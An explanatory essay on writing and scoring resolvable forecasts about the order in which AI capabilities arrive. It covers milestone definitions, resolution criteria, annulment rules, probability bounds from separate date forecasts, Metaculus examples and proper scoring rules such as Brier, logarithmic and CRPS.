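# Writing resolvable forecasts about the order in which AI capabilities arrive

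## What a forecast about order is, and the terms needed to write one

A forecast about order is a prediction of which of two developments will come first, and sometimes by how much. In artificial intelligence, the developments are usually capabilities, such as proving hard theorems or running a factory without staff. People often make these forecasts in conversation, but mostly in words that nobody could later judge right or wrong.

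"AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem before a robot can fold the laundry" is a claim about order. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven math problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for solving each one since 2000. By December 2026, it should be easy to tell whether the claim came true.

A reader inclined to say yes would point to 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Robots still had trouble with laundry. A month later, the headline of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) called laundry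 "the real test". Even the success that *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described in December was narrow. The machine's maker said it folded white towels in a French industrial laundry for 18 hours, with a 99.5% success rate and at 68% of a human worker's pace.

The case for answering no is about as good. By 2022 Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, had taught a robot to fold a towel in a minute and a half, down from 20 minutes, according to NPR reporting relayed in Slashdot's *The Difficulty of Creating a Laundry-folding Robot*. If towels don't count, humanoid robots were folding clothes at a Beijing trade show covered in People's Daily Online's *Future home helpers* (2026) on 21 August, 18 days before OpenAI's announcement. Another candidate date is 1 October, when ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) relayed a company's claim that its robot could load the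 washer as well.

Both readers have their facts right, but they disagree about what "fold the laundry" means, and the sentence doesn't define it. Someone who takes "solve" to mean "collect the prize" and "the laundry" to mean everything in the basket could argue that neither event has happened yet.

### The terms

The first step in repairing the sentence is to replace each half with a **milestone**, an event, defined in writing, that marks the arrival of a capability. One example is the "superhuman coder" of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, defined AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She called the 25% arbitrary,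 and warned that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. This problem is worse for claims about order because they depend on two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, separates a technical capability from its deployment and from the change in society that follows. Comparing the first laboratory demonstration of one technology with the commercial use of another biases the result.

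The **arrival date** is the date on which a milestone counts as reached under the stated rules. Different rules can give the same event different dates, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) dates the announcement of a proof by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to 20 November 2026. Two organisations that work on Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Before it pays the prize, the Clay institute also wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The arrival date is therefore 20 November if the rules require an announcement, 21 November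 if they require those endorsements, and still unknown if they require broad acceptance. A one-day difference rarely affects which of two milestones arrives first, but an open-ended delay can reverse their order.

**Resolution criteria** are the written rules that fix what outcome counts as yes, no or void. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, likens them to a legal contract between the people who forecast and the people who score them. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covers the Millennium problems, but only counts a solution that an AI reaches "independently" and that appears in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Alpöge, by his own account, guided the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *What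 does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) treats the proof as the work of an employee with an AI tool. That is probably not independent operation, and the proof is 17 million lines of code rather than a journal article. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the mathematics of 2026 correctly and still not have a "yes" on this question.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a rough test of whether criteria are good enough, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test". Criteria pass if someone who could see the future could tell you definitively whether they had been met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because nobody has settled how to tell such a goal from one the creators did supply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI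 Evaluation* (2026) uses a less demanding version, in which an AI agent judges whether ten people looking at a draft question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome. The laundry sentence fails both tests. Metaculus also advises writers to cover edge cases and to name a fallback in case the chosen data source disappears, which could well happen when a question runs for ten years.

The **resolver** is the person, panel, document or program that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only administrators may resolve questions, though they delegate some important ones to a named individual or council. The choice of resolver can change the answer. The Riemann milestone arrived in November 2026 if the resolver is the Lean checker, but it is still pending if the resolver is the Clay institute. Some milestones pass the clairvoyance test but can't easily be judged by any ordinary resolver.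 Cotra defines "adequacy" in AI research as the point at which machines could make some progress, however slow, with every human removed. A clairvoyant could date that point, but Cotra notes that nobody else easily could, because no company would hand its research over to systems that were only just able to do it.

A question is **annulled** when the resolver declares it void, so that nobody is scored or paid. Metaculus labels a question "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question failed to cover them or relied on an assumption that didn't hold. Forecasters aren't scored in either case, so "annulled" can cover both. Even a popular question can be annulled. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), about ordering through a major AI interface, had about 1,300 forecasters, who together put the chance at 75%,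 and was annulled 20 days after it opened.

A **probability forecast**, finally, is a number between 0 and 100% attached to an outcome, where a pundit would offer a yes or a no. For dates and gaps it becomes a spread of probability over many possible values. At one stage in 2026 the forecasters on Metaculus gave 3 September 2027 as their median date for the first "weakly general" AI system, with a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and another quarter after 1 November 2029. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can; the "weak" version sets a lower bar.)

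### Four ways to state an order claim

The simplest form is plain order, in which X happens before Y. For example, Metaculus forecasters have put the chance that mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, will happen before AGI at 0.5%. Some questions leave Y implicit. When the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, the implicit alternative was that human mathematicians would solve it first. Forecasters gave AI a 38% chance in November 2025, ten months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Plain order also covers a much-discussed claim about the pace of AI, that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

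A forecast about order alone treats a lead of 18 days the same as a lead of 18 years. People are often arguing about the size of the lead, so they want a forecast with a margin, such as "AI will not match the best research engineers more than 24 months before robots can run a chip factory." The general form is "X will not precede Y by more than N months." A market on Manifold, a prediction site, is similar. It is about whether six months or less will separate AGI from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its creator distrusted criteria picked by a single author, so the outcome depends on monthly polls of Manifold's users. The AGI poll leaves AGI undefined, and a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed when the market opened. The polls do produce an answer, but they measure when opinion shifts, which may be before or after the technology arrives.

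The third form drops the yes or no and has forecasters estimate the gap itself. Write T for an arrival date. The signed gap is

G = T(Y) − T(X),

which is positive when X comes first and negative when Y does. Plain order is then the claim that G is greater than zero, and the claim with a margin is the claim that G is at most N. One spread of probability over G therefore answers every question of the first two kinds, for any N. In February 2025 the forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* were estimating the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output stands 25% above every earlier year. Their median was 3.45 years, and a quarter of the probability lay below −2.24 years. So they gave somewhere between 25% and 50% to the two events coming in the opposite order from the one their median implies, which is a good deal of doubt for a headline figure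 of three and a half years to conceal. The crowd was also small: a version of the page on Metaculus with 63 forecasters instead of 62 has a median of 4.16 years.

That question's title is also ambiguous. A positive answer could put the jump in output before AGI or after it, so the criteria need to define which order counts as positive. Other gap questions avoid the problem by assuming the order. For example, casens (2021) asked for the number of months from weak AGI to superintelligence in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. At one point in 2026, the Metaculus median was 28.1 months, with the middle half of the probability between 8.45 and 117 months. Assuming the order works as long as nobody seriously doubts which comes first.

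The last form is a list of events, each of which may or may not happen before one reference event. In Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, the reference event is the first release to outside customers of an AI system that scores above 95% on a published AGI scale, an average over ten equally weighted areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% on it and GPT-5 scored 58%. Under the terms, the scale's creators or a third party working to a comparable standard must score the system within six months of release. At one point traders gave a 48% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% before the reference event, and a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce it had achieved AGI, in the sense that matters for its contract with Microsoft. A list like this takes little work to write, since every item uses the same careful definition. But it doesn't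 show the order in which the listed events will happen, and their probabilities move together, because a five-year delay in the reference event gives all of them five more years to happen.

### Why people ask about order as well as dates

Most public debate about AI is about dates, especially when AGI will arrive. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the fullest case for asking about order. Its starting point is that early changes affect who holds power, what tools people have and how they think about AI, and therefore what it makes sense to do about later changes.

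If AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, AGI arrives in a world much like the present one, and the thing to prepare is automated safety research, perhaps with a coordinated slowdown. If AI instead first transforms how people find information and make decisions, large-scale coordination that looks hopeless now may become feasible, and plans that depend on today's institutions for collective judgement lose their value. Two people could agree on the year AGI will arrive and still need different plans because they expect different things to come before it. Forethought concludes that understanding the early changes would be "at least as action-guiding as understanding AI timelines".

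Forethought argues that even if AGI matters most, having everyone focus on it is a bet on the first path, where little changes before AGI arrives. The bet might be right if progress is too fast for earlier technologies to spread, or if the people preparing now have unusual influence in that scenario. Forethought doubts both, arguing that technology rarely advances in large jumps and that current systems already look close to the kind that could change a good deal. It doesn't call the bet clearly wrong, and after the events of 2026 the speed of progress seems a more serious worry than it did when Forethought made the argument.

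The time between capabilities matters as well as their order, because a government that expects one year between automated research and automated industry has very different work to do from one that expects ten. Cotra expects AI research to take perhaps a couple of years to go from adequacy to "parity", where removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would. She expects it to reach "supremacy", where removing the humans would speed progress up, within another year. Automation of the physical side, from mines and power plants to chip factories, comes after that.

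Contingency plans also contain order claims, often without anyone noticing. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to set observable triggers for rethinking their assumptions, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. Such a trigger helps only if it fires enough months before whatever it is meant to warn of, so relying on one means making an order claim with a minimum lead.

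The order of two milestones can be more certain than the date of either, because some causes of uncertainty about dates, such as the supply of chips or money, would delay many milestones together. It can also be less certain if the milestones are close together and their order depends on how they are defined, as in the laundry example.

None of this shows that anyone can forecast order well. Forethought is more confident that the question matters than it is in its tentative answers, and the transformations it discusses are far too loosely defined to count as milestones. For example, "AI changes how people make decisions" has no arrival date until someone specifies what would count as its arrival.

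### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Logic and mathematics can settle what a claim about order means and how to score it fairly, but they provide no information about AI. Private wagers show which terms two people accepted with their own money at stake, and where the wording later proved inadequate, but they are few and the people who make them are unusual. Forecasting platforms supply many questions, with dated probabilities and a record of resolutions and annulments, but they have too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against, a shortage Sarma and colleagues note in the field generally. Tests of AI systems come closest to establishing an arrival date, provided the test remains useful until the question resolves, and leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Expert surveys collect estimates for many milestones from the same people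 at once, so readers can infer an order from the answers, but a change of framing alone can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. Survey forecasts can do well over short periods. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared one set with the results for 2025, the median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

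## What the claim says in every possible outcome

In a forecast such as "X will not precede Y by more than N months", one of the events may never happen, or may happen only after people have stopped tracking the forecast, even though the wording suggests that both will occur. Metaculus acknowledges that even good question writers rarely cover every possible outcome. A claim about order has more possible outcomes than most questions because it involves two events, but the full list is still short.

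In terms of arrival dates, the claim is

T(Y) − T(X) ≤ N.

The words "more than" make the claim true when the gap is exactly N months. If we assign an infinite date to a milestone that never arrives, the formula also covers the cases where only one of the two arrives. When neither arrives, the formula is undefined because infinity minus infinity has no value. Writing the claim as T(Y) ≤ T(X) + N, which means that Y arrives no later than N months after X, avoids this problem.

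| What happens | The claim is | It settles |
|---|---|---|
| Y arrives first | true | when Y arrives |
| X and Y arrive together | true | on that date |
| X arrives first, Y follows within N months | true | when Y arrives |
| X arrives first, Y follows after more than N months | false | once N months have passed since X |
| X arrives, Y never does | false | once N months have passed since X |
| Y arrives, X never does | true | when Y arrives |
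| Neither ever arrives | true | never, unless the terms set a final date |

The claim is one-sided, so it is true even if Y arrives twenty years before X. The person who made it may have meant that the two would arrive close together, which would require the signed gap to lie between −N and N. Manifold's six-month market on AGI and superintelligence is also one-sided. It resolves yes even if the superintelligence poll reaches a majority before the AGI poll does, an outcome its creator called a contradiction.

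Ties are more common than they sound, because many arrival dates are coarse. When a Metaculus question gives only a month, it resolves by default to the middle of that month, so two milestones reached in the same month would tie whatever their true order. A tie makes "X will precede Y" false and "X will not precede Y" true. In the most extreme tie, a single system reaches both milestones at once. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, about AGI followed within six months by a transformative superintelligence, explicitly states that the first AGI may itself be the superintelligence. However, its answer options include "Before 2030" and "After 2030 / Never", which, read literally, leave out 2030. The second of these also covers a fast take-off in 2035, a slow take-off and a world with no AGI.

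A milestone may also have arrived before the forecast opens. Metaculus once had a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that the feature already existed, and the question resolved as ambiguous. If Y already exists, an order claim is true from the start. If X already exists, the clock is already running, and the claim becomes a forecast of Y's date.

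### The clock starts when X arrives

The claim settles at the earlier of two dates, T(Y) and T(X) + N. If Y arrives while the claim is still open, X has either not arrived or arrived at most N months earlier, so the claim is true. If N months pass after X arrives and Y still hasn't arrived, the claim is false.

Until X arrives, the passage of time alone cannot make the claim false. For example, if X is AI that matches the best research engineers, Y is robots that can run a chip factory, and the margin is 24 months, then after five years with neither, all 24 months are still left to run. The creator of the six-month market on Manifold described the same condition, writing that "a clock will begin ticking" when the AGI poll first gets a majority. The terms don't give a date for ending the market if that majority never comes.

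A forecast that will be scored needs a last date on which X may count and a final date N months after it. If N is 24 and X counts until the end of 2030, the question must be able to stay open until the end of 2032, and Y must be able to count for all of that time. A single deadline of 31 December 2030 for both would be too early. If X arrived on 1 July 2030, Y would have had only six of its 24 months when the question ended. Calling the claim true at that point would credit it only because the question closed early, and annulling it would discard a forecast that was 18 months from an answer.

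The single deadline does more damage when the margin is larger. If the resolver treats unfinished cases as true, the claim can be false only if X arrives before 2029. A question with the same terms that opened in January 2029 could never resolve false. Metaculus objects to questions with no clear mechanism for resolving no because it says they create a bias and bad incentives, and careless subtraction can turn an order claim into one of these questions.

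The gap question that casens wrote on Metaculus, about the months from weak AGI to superintelligence, has dates that fit the rule. It closes on 1 January 2150, and its scheduled resolution is 50 years later, on 1 January 2200. Fifty years is 600 months, which is also the top of the scale on which forecasters answer. (Metaculus treats scheduled dates as approximate, so this may be luck.)

The final date may also need to allow for slow reporting. When an event on Manifold's pre-AGI list happens, a resolver can be sure it came before AGI only after the six months allowed for scoring a new system have passed.

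If the claim sets a last date for X of 31 December 2030 and neither capability has arrived by then, the claim can be resolved on 1 January 2031, without waiting for 2032. The forecaster still has to decide what "neither by the deadline" should count as.

### If X never happens

Logically, the claim "X will not precede Y" is true if X never happens, because something that never happens doesn't precede anything. The Manifold list applies the same logic to positive claims, so an event that never happens resolves no because it didn't come before AGI. Paired questions such as "X will precede Y" and "Y will precede X" are both false if neither milestone arrives, so their probabilities can add up to much less than 100%.

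The trouble with counting the claim as true is that people can be right for reasons unrelated to order. Imagine a forecaster with these beliefs about X and Y, where the deadline is the last date on which X may count:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| X arrives by the deadline, and Y comes earlier or within the margin | 20% |
| X arrives by the deadline, and Y misses the margin | 20% |
| Y arrives by the deadline, X doesn't | 10% |
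| Neither arrives by the deadline | 50% |

If the claim counts as true when X never arrives, this forecaster should say 80%. Most of that 80% comes from doubt that X will arrive at all, though a reader could mistake it for confidence that Y will keep up with X. If the claim is annulled when X never arrives, only the top two rows count, and the right answer is 50% because the forecaster has no idea whether Y will keep up. As a compromise, the resolver can annul the claim only when neither milestone arrives, which makes the right answer 30 out of 50, or 60%. The same beliefs therefore give three different forecasts, depending on a line in the terms that many readers would skip.

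Annulling turns the forecast into a conditional one, about whether Y will come in time if X arrives by the deadline. The philosopher Frank Ramsey likewise thought of a conditional as void when its "if" part turns out false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, his idea is the main motivation for logics with a third value besides true and false, which Bruno de Finetti and others developed. In an example from *Betting on conditionals*, two people bet on whether crime will rise if unemployment does, and they call the bet off if unemployment doesn't rise. A called-off bet was still a good one to make if the conditional probability was high, but neither person can learn that from the result.

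Metaculus' conditional pairs collect one forecast for the case where a condition holds and another for the case where it doesn't. In Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast for the case that occurs. An order claim has no useful forecast for the case where X doesn't arrive, because there is then no gap between arrivals to predict, so years of forecasting may go unscored.

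Annulling the forecast when X doesn't arrive by the deadline can also delay the answer. If Y arrives first, the resolver has to wait for X or the deadline to learn whether the forecast counts. If a missing X makes the claim true instead, the resolver can settle it as soon as Y arrives. The compromise rule also avoids the wait.

If the aim is to learn about order, annulling the claim when X misses the deadline is usually better than counting it as true, provided the writer also publishes a separate question on whether X will arrive by then. Readers can combine the two forecasts to calculate how likely the claim would be to count as true under the other rule. For example, if X has a 40% chance of arriving and Y then has a 50% chance of missing the margin, the claim has a 20% chance of being false and an 80% chance of being true. Readers given only the 80% couldn't work out the other two probabilities.

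Counting the claim as true makes more sense if the purpose is to measure a danger. A government worried that research will be automated years before industry wants to know the probability of that outcome, and it is equally safe from it whether industry keeps up or research is never automated. A sceptic who thinks X is impossible can also fairly object to annulment, because if X never happens, the sceptic gets no credit for being right.

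### Why forecasts of the two dates don't settle the order

Existing forecasts that give separate probability distributions for X's date and Y's date don't determine the probability of the order claim, because neither contains any information about how the two dates depend on each other.

Suppose both arrival dates follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. X has a mean of 24 months from now and Y a mean of 30. Both have a standard deviation of 12, which means that about two thirds of the probability lies within 12 months of the mean. (The model is crude. It gives X a 2% chance of having arrived before the forecast began.) The signed gap then has a mean of 6 months, and its standard deviation is

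√(12² + 12² − 2ρ · 12 · 12),

where ρ is the correlation between the dates, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they move in perfect step. With no correlation the gap's standard deviation is 17.0 months. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 7.6, because most of what delays X delays Y as well. For a margin of 12 months, the claim has a probability of 0.64 in the independent case and 0.79 in the correlated one, though the forecasts for X and Y are identical in both.

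| Margin N | Probability if ρ = 0 | Probability if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 24 months | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Correlation keeps the gap closer to its mean of 6 months, so it makes the claim more likely when the margin is wider than 6 months and less likely when the margin is narrower.

A moratorium would delay many AI milestones at once, as a shortage of chips or money could, and one general-purpose model may reach several within a few months. One milestone may also bring about another, most obviously if automated AI research speeds up everything after it. But pursuing one milestone can also delay another. A company that puts all its chips and engineers into coding agents may get to useful robots later than it otherwise would. Each milestone arrives only once, so forecasters can't measure the correlation from past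 cases and have to assume a figure, which they should state.

Without an assumption about the connection, the two separate forecasts can provide only a range. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov posed the general problem for the sum of two uncertain quantities, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, correct some later versions of the result and give the bounds for a difference. They are interested in medical trials, which have the same structure. Researchers see how one group does with a drug and another does without it, but they never see the same patient both ways, so they can't tell how the benefit varies from person to person.

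For an order claim, the calculation starts from the expression

P(T(Y) ≤ t + N) − P(T(X) < t),

evaluated at every date t. The lower bound on the claim's probability is the largest value of this expression, or 0 if it is never positive. The upper bound is 1 plus its smallest value, or simply 1 if it is never negative. The reasoning behind the lower bound is short. If Y has arrived by t + N and X hadn't arrived before t, the gap is at most N. The difference between the two probabilities is the least chance that both of those things are true.

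In the example, the largest value comes at month 21. The chance that Y arrives by month 33 is 0.60, and the chance that X arrives before month 21 is 0.40, so the claim has a probability of at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The probability could be as high as 1, which would happen if the gap were always 6 months. The two forecasts are quite specific, but they narrow the claim's probability only to between 0.20 and 1.

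The probability reaches the bottom of that range only in the strange case where Y arrives more than a year after X 80% of the time and more than a year before X the rest of the time. If we also assume that the two dates follow a joint normal distribution, even perfect negative correlation lowers the probability only to 0.60, but that assumption doesn't follow from the separate forecasts.

Zhang and Richardson's correction matters for dates counted in whole months. Some earlier formulas had "X by t" where the expression above has "X before t". The two have the same probability when the distribution is continuous, but they differ when a single month has a nonzero probability. In one of their examples, where each quantity has only three possible values, the older formula gives a lower bound of 0, but the correct bound is 0.2.

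### Subtracting one median from another

People who have two date forecasts rarely compute bounds. They subtract the medians and call the result the expected gap. Here are three equally likely scenarios, in months from now:

| Scenario | X arrives | Y arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both early | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Y stalls | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Both late | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Median | 24 | 66 | 12 |

The difference between the medians is 42 months, but the median gap is 12. No scenario has a gap anywhere near 42, because the medians for X and Y come from different scenarios. Someone who subtracted the medians would bet against the claim that X will not precede Y by more than 24 months, and would lose in two out of three scenarios. Means don't have this problem, since their difference (62 minus 32, or 30 months) equals the mean gap, but forecasting platforms mostly publish medians.

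A well-known puzzle about Metaculus may be an example of this. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared three questions. The median date was 14 April 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI and 26 January 2031 for the first "general" AI, about 57 months later. But the median on casens' question, which is about the gap itself, was 25.82 months.

A participant in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?*, a discussion of career advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already noticed the mismatch. The two dates were 11 years apart, but a direct forecast of the gap was about ten months. Another participant called it an inconsistency that people had "pointed out at least twice before". The mismatch is smaller now, but it remains after both discussions.

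| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference | Direct gap question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the LessWrong post | 14 Apr 2026 | 26 Jan 2031 | 57 months | 25.8 months |
| Late October 2025 | 27 Sep 2027 | Jun 2033 | about 68 months | 32.8 months |
| Later in 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

The difference is large and unstable. Earlier in 2026, the Metaculus medians were 23 June 2028 and February 2033, about 56 months apart, so the difference shrank by a third within the year.

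One commenter on the LessWrong post gave the explanation shown in the three scenarios above. Even if the same people answered all three questions with perfect consistency, one median wouldn't have to equal the difference between the other two. This explanation applies when forecasts are lopsided, as these are. At one point the median on casens' question was 29.9 months, with a quarter of the probability below 8.15 months, a quarter above 120, and 12.1% above 600, the top of the scale.

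The bounds can show whether this explanation is possible. This test uses the later 2026 figures and treats the direct question as if it were about general AI. A median gap of 28.1 months is impossible only if the lower bound for that margin is above 0.5 or the upper bound is below 0.5. The published quartiles rule out both. For instance, weak AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by November 2029, and general AI has more than a 50% chance of arriving by March 2032, 28 months later, which is close enough to the 28.1-month gap. One coherent person could therefore hold all three medians, though this doesn't mean the crowd reached them by coherent reasoning.

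Other commenters suggested less flattering explanations. Different people may answer the different questions. The forecaster counts support this, since in 2026 the gap question on Metaculus had 357 forecasters, while the date questions had about 1,800 and 1,900. Some forecasters also forget to update, a problem Metaculus reduces but doesn't remove by giving recent forecasts more weight. Another commenter suspected that too few traders were motivated enough to exploit the discrepancy, but this fits poorly because Metaculus isn't a market, and nobody there can profit by buying one forecast and selling another.

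The questions may also not measure the same stretch of time. The direct question ends with "superintelligent AI", whereas the subtraction ends with "general AI", a system that has to pass a two-hour Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), assemble a model Ferrari, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. The post's author thought the two endpoints had the same definition. If superintelligence is the higher bar, as its name suggests, the direct gap should be longer than the subtracted one. It is shorter, so a difference between the endpoints would make the mismatch harder to explain. A difference between the starting points could help explain it. The author wasn't sure which definition of weak AGI the direct question used, and a stricter one would make the gap start later and so shorten it.

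A sceptic in the career-advice discussion argued that nobody had ever shown crowd forecasts to have any validity over such long periods, so all of these explanations might be attempts to explain noise. Someone replied that careful reasoning can still be useful in forecasting AGI. Neither side could cite resolved questions as evidence, and the gap question can't resolve until both of its milestones have arrived.

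## How to score a forecast about order

When an order claim resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The standard reference is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which defines a rule as proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse.

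The most obvious rule, scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, isn't proper because it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. Someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

Two proper rules are in wide use. I​n both versions below, the score is a penalty, so lower is better. The Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. If the forecaster's real belief is q, the expected penalty is

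q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

The logarithmic score is −log₂ p if the claim proves true and −log₂(1 − p) if it proves false, in units called bits. The expected penalty is

−q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p),

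which reaches its minimum where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p). That again means p = q.

Two forecasters agree about each date but disagree about how closely the dates move together, so they give probabilities of 0.64 and 0.79 for a 12-month margin. Here is how both rules score those probabilities.

| Forecast | Brier, claim true | Brier, claim false | Log, claim true | Log, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
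| 0.64 | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.64 bits | 1.47 bits |
| 0.79 | 0.044 | 0.624 | 0.34 bits | 2.25 bits |

The bolder forecast scores better if the claim is true and worse if it is false, and the loss is larger than the gain. Under the Brier score, it does better on average only if the claim's real probability is above 0.715, halfway between the two forecasts.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most near certainty. A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite. Metaculus, which bases its scores on the logarithmic rule, avoids this by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

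### What a yes-or-no score discards

A yes-or-no score depends only on whether the gap between the two arrivals meets the margin. A forecast that X will arrive at least 12 months before Y gets the same score if Y arrives 11 months after X as it does if Y arrives 11 years before X.

A ranked probability score keeps some of the lost information. It divides the outcomes into three, in order: Y comes first (or ties), X comes first but inside the margin, and X comes first by more than the margin. Let a be the forecast probability of the first outcome, and b the probability of the first two together. The penalty is

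(a − A)² + (b − B)²,

where A is 1 if Y came first or tied, B is 1 if Y came no later than the margin allows, and each is otherwise 0. This is just the Brier score for plain order added to the Brier score for the claim with a margin. A sum of proper scores is itself proper.

The 0.64 forecaster gives the three outcomes 36%, 28% and 36%. The 0.79 forecaster gives them 21%, 58% and 21%.

| What happens | Penalty for the 0.64 forecaster | Penalty for the 0.79 forecaster |
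|---|---|---|
| Y comes first | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| X comes first, Y follows within 12 months | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| X comes first by more than 12 months | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If Y comes first, the 0.79 forecaster gets the better yes-or-no score, even though the other forecaster thought that outcome more likely. With the ranked score, the other forecaster does better.

For a forecast of the signed gap itself, the natural extension is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(s) for the forecast probability that the gap is at most s months. If the gap turns out to be g, the penalty is

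CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ g})² ds,

where 1{s ≥ g} is 1 when s is at least g and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery describe the CRPS as the integral of the Brier scores at every threshold. For a gap, this amounts to scoring "X will not precede Y by more than s months" for every possible s at once. The result is in months, and for someone who names a single number it is the size of their error. A pundit who says "ten months" can therefore compete with someone who supplies a whole distribution.

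Suppose the gap turns out to be 14 months. The 12-month claim is false, so the yes-or-no score heavily penalizes the forecaster who gave it 0.79. But that forecaster's distribution was concentrated around six months, which wasn't far off, and it gets a better CRPS than the 0.64 forecaster's, 4.9 months against 5.4. If the gap is 60 months instead, the CRPS is 49.7 months for the 0.79 forecaster and 44.4 for the more cautious one.

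Metaculus instead scores dates and quantities by the logarithm of the probability density at the value that occurred. Forecasters get no credit for probability they placed near that value. Gneiting and Raftery report disagreement about whether they should, and atmospheric scientists argue that they should. The atmospheric scientists seem to be right about order claims, because arrival dates can often be disputed by a month or two. Changing the gap between two arrivals by one month changes the CRPS by at most one month, but it can change the answer to a yes-or-no question.

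A score for the gap ignores when the two milestones arrive. To score both dates together, Gneiting and Raftery offer the energy score:

ES = E‖Z − t‖ − ½ E‖Z − Z′‖.

Here t is the actual pair of dates, Z and Z′ are two independent draws from the forecast, ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance, and E means the average. A scorer can estimate the score by drawing a few thousand pairs from the forecast. The logarithm of the joint density also works as a score. If X arrives in month 30 and Y in month 40, the 0.79 forecaster's joint logarithmic score is better by 0.86 bits. Scoring the two dates separately would always produce a tie, because the forecasters' forecasts for each date are identical.

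A joint score mixes skill at predicting order with skill at predicting dates, so someone who predicts the gap perfectly but places both milestones five years too early will do badly. If the question is about order, scoring the gap is better.

### When a date is still missing

Many milestones won't have arrived when a question closes, so their dates will be censored. Statisticians have long faced this problem in survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as death or mechanical failure, when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

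The solution in Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, is to apply the same cut-off to the forecast as to the facts, and then use an ordinary proper score. If a question closes at date c, the logarithmic penalty is

- −log f(t) if the milestone arrives at a date t no later than c, where f is the forecast density;
- −log(1 − F(c)) if it doesn't arrive by c, where F(c) is the forecast probability that it would.

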